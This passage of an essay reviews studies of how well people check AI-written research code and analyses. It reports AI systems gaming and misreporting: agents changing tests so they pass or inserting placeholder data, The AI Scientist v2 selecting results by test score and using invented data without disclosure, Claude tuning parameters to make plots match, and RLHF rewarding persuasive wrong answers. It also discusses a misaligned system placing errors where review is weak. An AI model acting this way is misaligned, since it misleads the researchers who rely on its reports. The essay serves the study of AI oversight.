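The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

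METR considers these figures unreliable. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which the trial required on some tasks. The developers and tasks missing from the data may be the ones where AI helps most, so the true reduction in time could be much larger. METR is therefore changing the trial's design. It thinks the AI tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, but warns that developers' own estimates of very large gains can be quite unreliable.

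Bowley takes the refusals as a sign of how reliant developers have become, though refusing could also be a sensible response to a tool that saves time. Either way, it has become harder to find out what experienced programmers can do without AI.

### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such skills matter more once a machine does the work. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to human operators, who mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than routine work demands, but they have had less practice than people who do the routine work by hand. They also become worse at watching the machine, because they learned what normal operation looks like by running the process themselves and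 now rarely do so. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the training operators need.

She also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned the work by hand and that their successors would not. Similarly, senior researchers at AI developers learned to program and analyse data before coding agents existed. Some of them may lose these skills, and some Anthropic employees have said they worry about losing theirs. New colleagues may never acquire these skills.

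### Detection rates after AI arrived

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after they began using AI. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, and used it in some examinations but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a relative drop of about a fifth.

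The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so other changes over the same period could explain the fall. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier, since the number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced, although AI has generally raised detection in randomised trials. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become so much worse at finding them that AI couldn't make up the difference.

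Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised in more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors may have kept the ability to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's help. If so, careful searching might return within weeks of switching the AI off, sooner than they would relearn a lost skill. Following them for several months without AI would help to show whether they had lost the skill or only the habit of searching carefully.

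### Learning with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at Anthropic on people learning a new skill. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python at least weekly, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

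According to Anthropic, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. People without it scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned debugging from their own mistakes, since they ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group. People in the AI group seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

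Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
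| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But participants chose these approaches themselves, and people who ask good conceptual questions may learn faster anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

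Other experiments had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, describes trials by Liu and colleagues with a total of 1,222 participants. AI help improved participants' immediate performance but worsened their later work without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. The overview also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. The gains were concentrated among participants who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. In these studies too, participants chose how to use the AI.

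Very skilled programmers may be better at using AI to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had been on the rosters of elite programming contests. The study's explanation is that people need skill without AI to qualify for these contests, which screens out those who let AI replace their practice. An AI developer that hires people based only on work they did with AI would lack this screen.

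Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour, and its participants had been told to work fast and had no need to know Trio afterwards. It shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not that experts lose what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant, because agents require less of the user. A larger effect would matter at an AI developer, where even senior researchers regularly encounter new tools and methods and may delegate the work they would have learned them from.

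### Which skills supervision needs

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few programmers today can read the machine code that their software turns into, but compilers, the programs that produce it, make so few mistakes that people can supervise software without that skill. A researcher who forgets the commands for drawing a plot has also lost little, because she can still see whether the axes and labels are right.

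Shen and Tamkin apply this reasoning to AI-written code. They expect low-level code writing, such as remembering function syntax, to matter less as AI tools spread, and left it out of their quiz. For supervising AI-written code, they emphasise debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it. Research needs further skills of this kind, such as recognising when a training run failed to finish or knowing how test questions can leak into training data.

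But people may learn the skills they still need through work they no longer need to do. The programmers without an assistant wrote code, made errors and became better at debugging. If a company's staff stop writing code, they may also lose some of their debugging skill, unless they practise it another way. The comparison with compilers also fails if an agent might be misaligned, because a compiler's rare bugs are accidents, while a misaligned agent could place its errors where its reviewers' skills had weakened.

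Lost skill, like less frequent checking, can cancel some of the benefit of a better agent. If a later agent makes fewer errors but its reviewers are out of practice and catch a smaller share of them, nearly as many errors may go undetected as before. The company would still see far fewer errors in review, so it might conclude that its work had become much safer.

Regular work without AI could preserve these skills and would give researchers a baseline for judging what AI adds. A company that asked for it might meet the same resistance as METR, whose developers did not want to give up their tools even though they were paid to take part.

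## Whether checking finds the errors

A researcher who has time to check and has kept up her skills can still miss errors. Premise 3 of the argument is that people miss many errors when they check work, and miss more as the volume of work grows. How many errors they find depends partly on the reviewer and partly on what is being checked.

### What makes output checkable

Output is easy to check when the reviewer knows what a right answer looks like, can test for it with little effort, can see the steps that produced the output, and can check it in a way that doesn't repeat the author's mistakes.

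A function that sorts a list of numbers is among the easiest AI output to check. The result should be in order and contain the same numbers as the input. A short program can test both on thousands of random lists in seconds, and it is unlikely to repeat the function's mistake, because checking order is a different task from sorting. But a test that checks only the order will pass a function that always returns an empty list.

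A wrong exclusion rule in a statistical analysis is harder to catch. Suppose a researcher asks an agent how the amount of training data affects test scores, and the agent's code drops every run that scored below 20% on the assumption that those runs had failed. Some scored badly only because they had little data, so dropping them makes extra data look less useful than it is. Nobody knows the true effect beforehand, so the result doesn't look wrong. The mistake is visible in one line of code, but the researcher has to read that line and question it. Running the code on simulated data with a known effect would expose the mistake only if some of the simulated scores were below 20%. A colleague who reanalyses the agent's cleaned file will get the same wrong answer, because the dropped runs are missing from it.

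A research conclusion, such as "the new data improved the model's reasoning", may have none of the four advantages. Settling whether this is true could take an experiment that the agent never ran. A finished report usually leaves out important steps, such as the explanations the agent considered and dropped. The reviewer may also share the agent's assumption that the test measures reasoning.

Without a better check, people judge work by how it reads. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of academic papers long took clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which did little harm while good writing was hard to produce, but that AI has ended the correlation. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), for example, an AI-generated literature review seemed competent at first but had left out eleven of the papers that the researchers had assigned. Someone could read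 the review closely and miss the omission, but comparing its references with the assigned list would reveal it in minutes.

### Looking for errors in published research

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors researchers find when asked to look for them. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science article, find errors in its code or data, and propose further analyses to test whether the results held up.

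Thirty-three teams worked without AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the other 35 teams, ChatGPT led the work, and the researchers agreed not to read the article, code or data themselves. The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

| | No AI | ChatGPT assisting | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
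| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect the article's claims) as teams assisted by ChatGPT. After statistical adjustment, the difference was about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

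The average team missed 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew were in the articles. The published regression implies that teams without AI missed roughly 78%, teams assisted by ChatGPT 82%, and teams led by ChatGPT 93%. The four-point gap between the first two could be due to chance, so the two measures give different estimates of how much ChatGPT's assistance hurt. The counts of major errors also varied widely among the teams without AI, and those using the statistics program Stata did best. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't help people find serious errors, and weaker evidence that it hindered them.

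The assisted teams could have ignored ChatGPT, so if it did hinder them, it was not because they were forced to use it. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have shifted some responsibility to the AI, as Skitka's students seem to have done. In later focus groups, members of assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the assisted teams that reproduced their results took an average of 93 minutes, compared with 82 for the teams without AI.

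Humans had written the faulty code, so the experiment tested ChatGPT as an aid to checking, not deference to AI-written work. The most telling result for premise 3 is that the teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results but missed nearly four-fifths of the known errors. Rerunning faulty code reproduces the fault. These teams were new to their articles, had other tasks to finish in the same seven hours and earned nothing extra for finding errors. A researcher checking an agent's work on her own project should do better, though the experiment didn't measure how much better.

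### Reading the paper or the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied flaws that a finished paper can hide. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two publicly available systems that carry out machine learning research from the idea to the written paper. They looked for four flaws:

- choosing benchmarks (standard tests) on which it is easy to score well
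- data leakage, which means letting test data influence training
- reporting whichever measure of success looks best
- running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test score, which they call post-hoc selection bias

Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a program has to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't use memorised results.

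Researchers found the clearest evidence for post-hoc selection bias. They gave each system sets of five candidate projects, ranked by their results on the data used to develop them. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Choosing a project by its test score inflates the reported result, because the best of five scores usually includes some luck. A reader who sees only the winning experiment can't tell that there were four others.

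Luo and colleagues did not find either system training on the test data, but both systems sometimes invented a dataset or used only part of the one supplied, and didn't always disclose this in the paper. In one set of runs, the researchers had secretly mislabelled 20% of the test data, so no valid method should have scored much above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of those runs. Anyone who knew the limit would have spotted the problem at once, but in real research the limit is usually unknown.

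The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the four flaws in finished projects, half of which contained one.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects it caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects it wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did barely better than chance. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where the model's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

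A human expert might notice more in the paper than this model did, or might lose patience with the logs. The improvement for data leakage would probably be smaller with real logs, because Luo and colleagues planted those flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, and a real log may record a flaw less plainly. But the general result is easy to believe. In the opening example, the logs show that the three excluded runs finished normally, and the agent's plot and summary don't.

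### Experts judging a conclusion

Logs don't establish whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts could judge that themselves. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

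The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had shown poor judgement about what the experiments established. One agent tried a few ways of detecting that a model's data had changed and, when these failed, concluded that no usable signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures.

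The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. The reviewers listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

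The human reviewers caught faulty conclusions, which counts against the strongest version of premise 3. But they had spent months on the same questions, they knew an AI had written the papers, and the faults were plain in the text. They may also have favoured their own approach. A harder test would hide one serious flaw in an otherwise good paper.

Few reviewers are so well prepared. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS twice had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. An AI developer's researchers may now be well prepared because they have worked on similar questions themselves. If they hand questions to agents from the first day, they will be less prepared to review the answers.

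### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025.

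Across the company, the number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. Human reviewers looked at 68% of changes, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review covered 84% of changes, up from about 19%. If all these figures start from the same period, the number of changes with a human reviewer's comment still grew by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9).

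The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of changes that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not seem to lead to a surge in bug fixes in the two weeks after merging.

Quality may have held steady, either because the missing human reviews would have caught little or because the automated reviewers caught the same problems. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers weren't simply approving them without scrutiny. But about 90% of changes were AI-written by the end, so a comparison within each month can't show whether reviewers had become less thorough with all changes.

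Alternatively, thinner review may have let through more faults that nobody has noticed yet. Developers revert a change only after finding something wrong with it, so the revert rate can hold steady while faults increase. In an invented example, if 4% of changes are faulty and developers later notice half of the faults, the revert rate is 2%. It is also 2% if 8% are faulty and they notice a quarter. He and colleagues accept that merge and revert rates miss many defects, and claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They measured the thinner review directly but inferred the steady quality from merge and revert rates, which depend on people noticing faults. Their findings fit the part of premise 3 about volume reducing scrutiny, but don't show how many more errors got through.

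Much depends on how well automated reviewers can replace human ones, which *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* does not measure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and the results give a reason for caution about relying on several AI reviewers at once. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1% for one of each. A second AI reviewer therefore seems to contribute fewer new criticisms than a human would. These figures don't show whether AI reviewers also miss the same errors, though the two are probably related.

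*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people who received AI reviews in a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the reviews useful, and 49.4% thought they overlooked points that a human would probably have caught.

### Errors that persuade

Some errors are hard to catch because of how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. If raters approve a persuasive wrong answer, the training rewards persuasion.

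Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now far out of date. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and its argument for that answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

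RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people more likely to accept their mistakes. The readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. When the training used general ratings of chatbot answers instead, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The students' acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points, and their overall rate of wrong judgements rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

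Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried and failed to reproduce part of this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered, and that the automated judge scoring answers during training was never given the passage. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When the researchers supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw its score rise while its accuracy fell.

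Chandna and colleagues redid only one of the three setups and did not repeat the experiment with human readers. The original acceptance rates therefore still describe how people judged those models, but they are weak evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. The code for the programming task had a milder form of the same fault, cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

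*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. In that study, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading selections of true facts. The study does not replicate Wen's result, because it measured misleading language rather than whether people failed to reject wrong answers.

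Training a model for approval can favour errors that reviewers miss, even if the model has no aim to deceive. A misaligned system could produce such errors deliberately. If reviewers catch 90% of one kind of error and 10% of another, and accidental errors are split equally between the two, they catch half of the accidental errors. A misaligned system that was trying to get an error past review and could tell the two kinds apart would choose the second kind, and the same reviewers, working just as hard, would catch only 10%. Tests with accidental or randomly planted errors, including those described above, would then overstate how well review protects against such a system.

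### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to make reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Brodeur and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that "cognitive forcing", or designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance. That finding doesn't show how much this would help researchers who review an agent's work. It would take little time, since two minutes of notes on each of 100 analyses is a little over three hours. A likelier problem is that people defend what they have written down. Wolczynski's self-described experts committed to an answer first and then mostly kept it despite sound advice, though nobody tested whether they would have accepted more of the advice without committing first.

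What the reviewer writes down also matters. The researcher in the opening example had hoped for a gain of about four points, so if she had written down the gain she expected, the faulty plot would have matched it and reassured her. If she had instead looked at the logs and written down which runs she would exclude, her list would have contradicted the agent.

A second remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. Brodeur and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Yet the readers in Wen's experiment received an argument with every answer and still accepted most of the wrong ones from the model trained with RLHF. Some of those arguments cited invented or selectively chosen evidence. Explanations take time to read, and a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing. An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer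 quicker to check. If an agent reports "I excluded run 14 because it crashed" and names the log file and the line that records the crash, the reviewer can check the claim in seconds instead of taking it on trust.

The third remedy, cheaper verification, has the clearest measured benefit. Journals already pay people to check papers thoroughly. Brodeur and colleagues cite average costs of about $365 to reproduce one economics study and $750 per article for the work of the American Economic Association's data editor. An automated screen can help journals decide which papers to check this way. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, access to logs and code raised the share of flawed projects caught from 47% to 78%, but with that access 30% of sound projects were wrongly flagged.

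Those rates would make the screen worth using even when errors are rare. Of 100 analyses with two errors, it would flag about 31, of which 1.6 would be wrong. That 5% error rate is above the 2.5% at which a half-hour check saved as much time as it took in the earlier example. If a researcher finds half of the errors in the analyses she checks, checking the 31 flagged ones would take about 15 hours and save about 31 hours of wasted work, while checking all 100 would take 50 hours and save 40.

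More than half of the errors would still get through, because the screen misses some and she misses some of the rest. The calculation also assumes that the screen doesn't change how she treats the other 69 analyses. It might well, since Chen's mammography readers missed more cancers when they used an AI that had left those cancers unmarked. Checking a few randomly chosen analyses by hand from those the screen didn't flag would show how many errors it was missing and give her a reason to keep looking at unflagged analyses.

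## How scientists check AI-written code and analyses

The people in the error-detection experiments knew they were supposed to look for errors, but scientists who use AI on their own projects decide what to check and when to stop. Premise 4 of the argument, that researchers work the way the experiments describe, therefore needs evidence about ordinary work.

The most direct evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues. In July and August 2025, they asked scientists who program to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the output was acceptable. They received 527 accounts and could classify 506.

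| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output, such as a table of results | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used knowledge of the subject, or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain its code | 2.8% |
| Ran a test suite (a set of automatic checks) | 2.8% |
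| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Worked out some of the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI tool | 0.4% |

Accounts could mention several checks, but 49.2% mentioned only one, and 7% mentioned none that the researchers could classify. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between the user and the AI, such as running the code or asking the same AI to explain it, from checks that bring in partly independent evidence, such as a hand calculation or a colleague's opinion. Fewer than one in ten accounts mentioned each type of comparison with an outside source or person.

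Scientists checked some kinds of work more thoroughly than others. In 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, the scientist reported running the code as the only check, compared with 7 of 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing. Running the code shows whether an error message has gone, but not whether the fix also changed a scientific assumption elsewhere in the code. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell from the accounts how often that happened. Just over half of those who used AI for a plot checked it by looking at it, which is enough for a cosmetic change such as thicker lines.

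Some respondents admitted checking less as the work grew. One wrote that the more complicated the code became, "the less I read it".

### Experience and confidence

Experienced programmers and beginners reported similar kinds and numbers of checks. The correlation between years of programming and the number of checks was −0.03. The experienced programmers may still have done the checks better, since a statistician with 20 years' experience and a first-year student can both say that they "inspected the output", but the statistician will probably notice more.

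Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate the tool's output. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with experience (a correlation of 0.28), but confidence in the tool did not (−0.01). Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, and the reverse was true of more experienced respondents. Beginners may be using AI for work they couldn't do alone, in which case they are the least able to judge the result. Confidence in the tool may look flat across experience levels only because few people have a recent example of using a tool they distrust.

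Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. Adding the five most common checks to a statistical model did not improve its predictions of this confidence, and the number of checks barely correlated with it (0.05). Confidence in the tool (correlation of 0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30) were much better predictors. These two ratings were almost unrelated to each other (0.02), so the pattern doesn't simply reflect some people being more confident about everything. Together they account for about a fifth of the variation in respondents' confidence in their evaluation.

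O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust in the tool may partly replace checking, or that people may not have reported all the checks they made, which would hide a real relationship. In either case, a scientist's confidence that she can evaluate AI output is poor evidence that she has checked it.

### Accepting code in bulk

The accounts come from the survey of 868 scientists mentioned earlier. Those who accepted more AI code at once tended to feel more productive, with a correlation of 0.31, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation. O'Brien and colleagues worried that this result was circular, because one productivity question asked about producing more lines of code, but the correlation was still 0.28 without that question.

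Scientists who made more use of formal practices such as testing, code review and version control (software that records every change to a file) felt less productive with AI. Beginners felt more productive than experienced programmers, but mainly among people who used few of these practices. One interpretation is that formal practices partly make up for inexperience, since a failed test or a critical colleague shows beginners faults that experienced programmers would have suspected anyway. But experience and formal practices together explained only 4% of the variation in how productive people felt, and the survey didn't measure whether their code was right. Beginners may actually gain the most from AI, and some people who accept a hundred lines of code at once use them as a skeleton and rewrite most of them.

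Scientists tested little of their code even without AI. Of the 868 respondents, 191 were unfamiliar with every formal practice in the survey. Among those who wrote the 506 accounts, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, yet only 2.8% mentioned a test suite when describing their use of AI. That gap doesn't show that AI made them stop testing, because each account covers a single task and people leave things out. Scientists may simply be producing more code with AI while testing as little as before.

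The accounts are also self-reported, and some respondents may have made themselves sound more careful than they were. Students wrote 40.5% of the accounts and faculty 16.6%. The survey did not ask for accounts from people who had given up on AI, some of whom quit because they had found too many mistakes. Most respondents mainly used ChatGPT, and only seven mainly used Claude Code, so the results provide little evidence about supervising coding agents.

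Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent at least weekly. Among economists, 39% used one that often. Of the agent users, 97% had AI write code for data analysis. The survey probably overstates adoption because it recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude.

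Anthropic gives no figures on how these researchers check the code or on the quality of their work. Agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers in six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they did not submit more papers to journals. They may already have been more productive before they adopted agents. More than a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents weekly, over twice the rate among tenured professors, so in many projects the person directing the agent presumably has the least experience in the subject.

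### Code that runs and is still wrong

Code that runs without errors can still be wrong for the data, and joining two tables is a common example. Suppose a medical researcher has one table showing how much each of four patients' blood pressure fell, and another listing the clinics they attended. She asks an AI tool to join the tables by patient so that she can compare clinics later. Patient D moved house twice and has three entries in the clinic table. A join pairs each row with every matching row in the other table, so the result has six rows, three of them for patient D.

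| Patient | Fall in blood pressure | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | North |
| B | 6 | North |
| C | 5 | South |
| D | 15 | North |
| D | 15 | South |
| D | 15 | East |

The true average fall is (4 + 6 + 5 + 15) / 4 = 7.5 points. The joined table counts the 15-point fall three times, which gives (4 + 6 + 5 + 15 + 15 + 15) / 6 = 10. The code produces no error message because a join is meant to repeat a row that has several matches. Every number in the table is a real measurement, and an average of 10 is believable. With 4,000 patients, nobody would spot the repeated rows by scrolling through them.

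Reading the code may not help either, since the same line would be correct if each patient had attended only one clinic. One of O'Brien's respondents tested AI-written code on two small made-up files whose answer was easy to work out. That is a good check, but it would catch this mistake only if one of the made-up patients had attended two clinics. Counting the rows before and after the join would reveal the problem in seconds.

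If the patients who moved had typical results, the average would hardly change. But the analysis would still treat six rows as six patients, which would make the result look more precise than it is.

Such silent errors are common when AI agents fail. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero on a task from one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a wrong result with no sign of failure, even though it had repeatedly checked its own work. This percentage covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent was wrong overall.

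Running the code may also become a weaker check as models improve. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) tested AI-written quantum solvers and found that the less capable models mostly failed by producing code that would not run or that misused existing software. It concludes that with more capable models the main difficulty is getting the science right. In a hypothetical example, an older model gets 40 scripts in 100 wrong and 30 of those crash, while a newer one gets 12 wrong and 3 of those crash. Running the code exposes 75% of the older model's errors but only 25% of the newer one's. Although the newer model makes 70% fewer errors, the number that get past this check falls only from 10 to 9.

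Agents can also invalidate a check that a scientist has already made. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026), an astronomer's guide based on his own experience, describes a project in which step 8 uses a data file from step 2. The researcher verifies both steps, but the agent later changes the step 2 script without telling her. The result of step 8 is then out of date, although she remembers checking it. Barnes recommends monitoring when each file last changed. He also thinks verification may be replacing coding as the slowest part of a project, because an agent can write in minutes thousands of lines that take days or weeks to validate.

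Passing tests are less reassuring when an AI agent wrote them. In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) warn, based on experience rather than measurement, that models often make a test pass by changing the test instead of solving the problem. An agent may also insert placeholder data that satisfies a test while the real code remains broken.

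One remedy is to check that the tests can detect errors. Barnes suggests breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and seeing whether any test fails. The medical researcher could add a duplicate row to her clinic table. If every test still passed, she would know that none of them could have caught the faulty join.

### Subject knowledge and diagnostic plots

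Scientists could object that counting test suites misses how they check their work, because they know roughly what a result should look like and draw plots designed to expose problems. O'Brien and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing a 2017 study by Paine and Lee which found that scientists may test their software with carefully chosen diagnostic plots instead of automatic tests. They also mention observations of experienced computational scientists who treated code with considerable scepticism but did nothing a software engineer would call testing.

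Some of the 506 accounts describe checks of this kind. One scientist looked for asymmetry in a matrix that should have been symmetric. Another calculated a few electric currents by hand to see whether the output was physically possible, and a third ran the code on a small dataset with a known result. Checks like these can catch errors that a general-purpose test suite would miss. A plot of the number of rows per patient would be enough to reveal the faulty join.

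*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that wrote valid, plausible but scientifically wrong code during work on TMAP8, a simulation program. Automatic checks alone did not find the error, but determined human review and extensive testing did. In another task, the agent ignored some data points and made up others when reading experimental measurements off a published figure. Plotting the agent's points over the original figure would probably reveal the difference.

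Such checks are weak because they depend on something looking odd. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts verify AI-generated analyses. The analysts first asked what the tool had done, then asked whether the data made sense once something looked off. If an error produces a believable answer, analysts may therefore never check whether the data make sense.

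### Two physicists' experience

In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, describes in detail how he used only text instructions to guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. He chose a problem that he was confident he could solve himself.

After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, and the plots matched what Schwartz expected. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the actual errors. Claude later plotted the result with an uncertainty band, but it left out one source of uncertainty because the variations seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so Schwartz could not have told which one was right by looking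 at them.

The worst error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. He then had Claude run the standard cross-checks in his field, such as whether the result reduces to the known answer in a simpler case, and each one revealed mistakes. Claude carried out each check in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which checks to make.

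Schwartz also had models from OpenAI and Google check Claude's calculations. They caught some errors, and he treated agreement among all three models as a good sign. But he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms.

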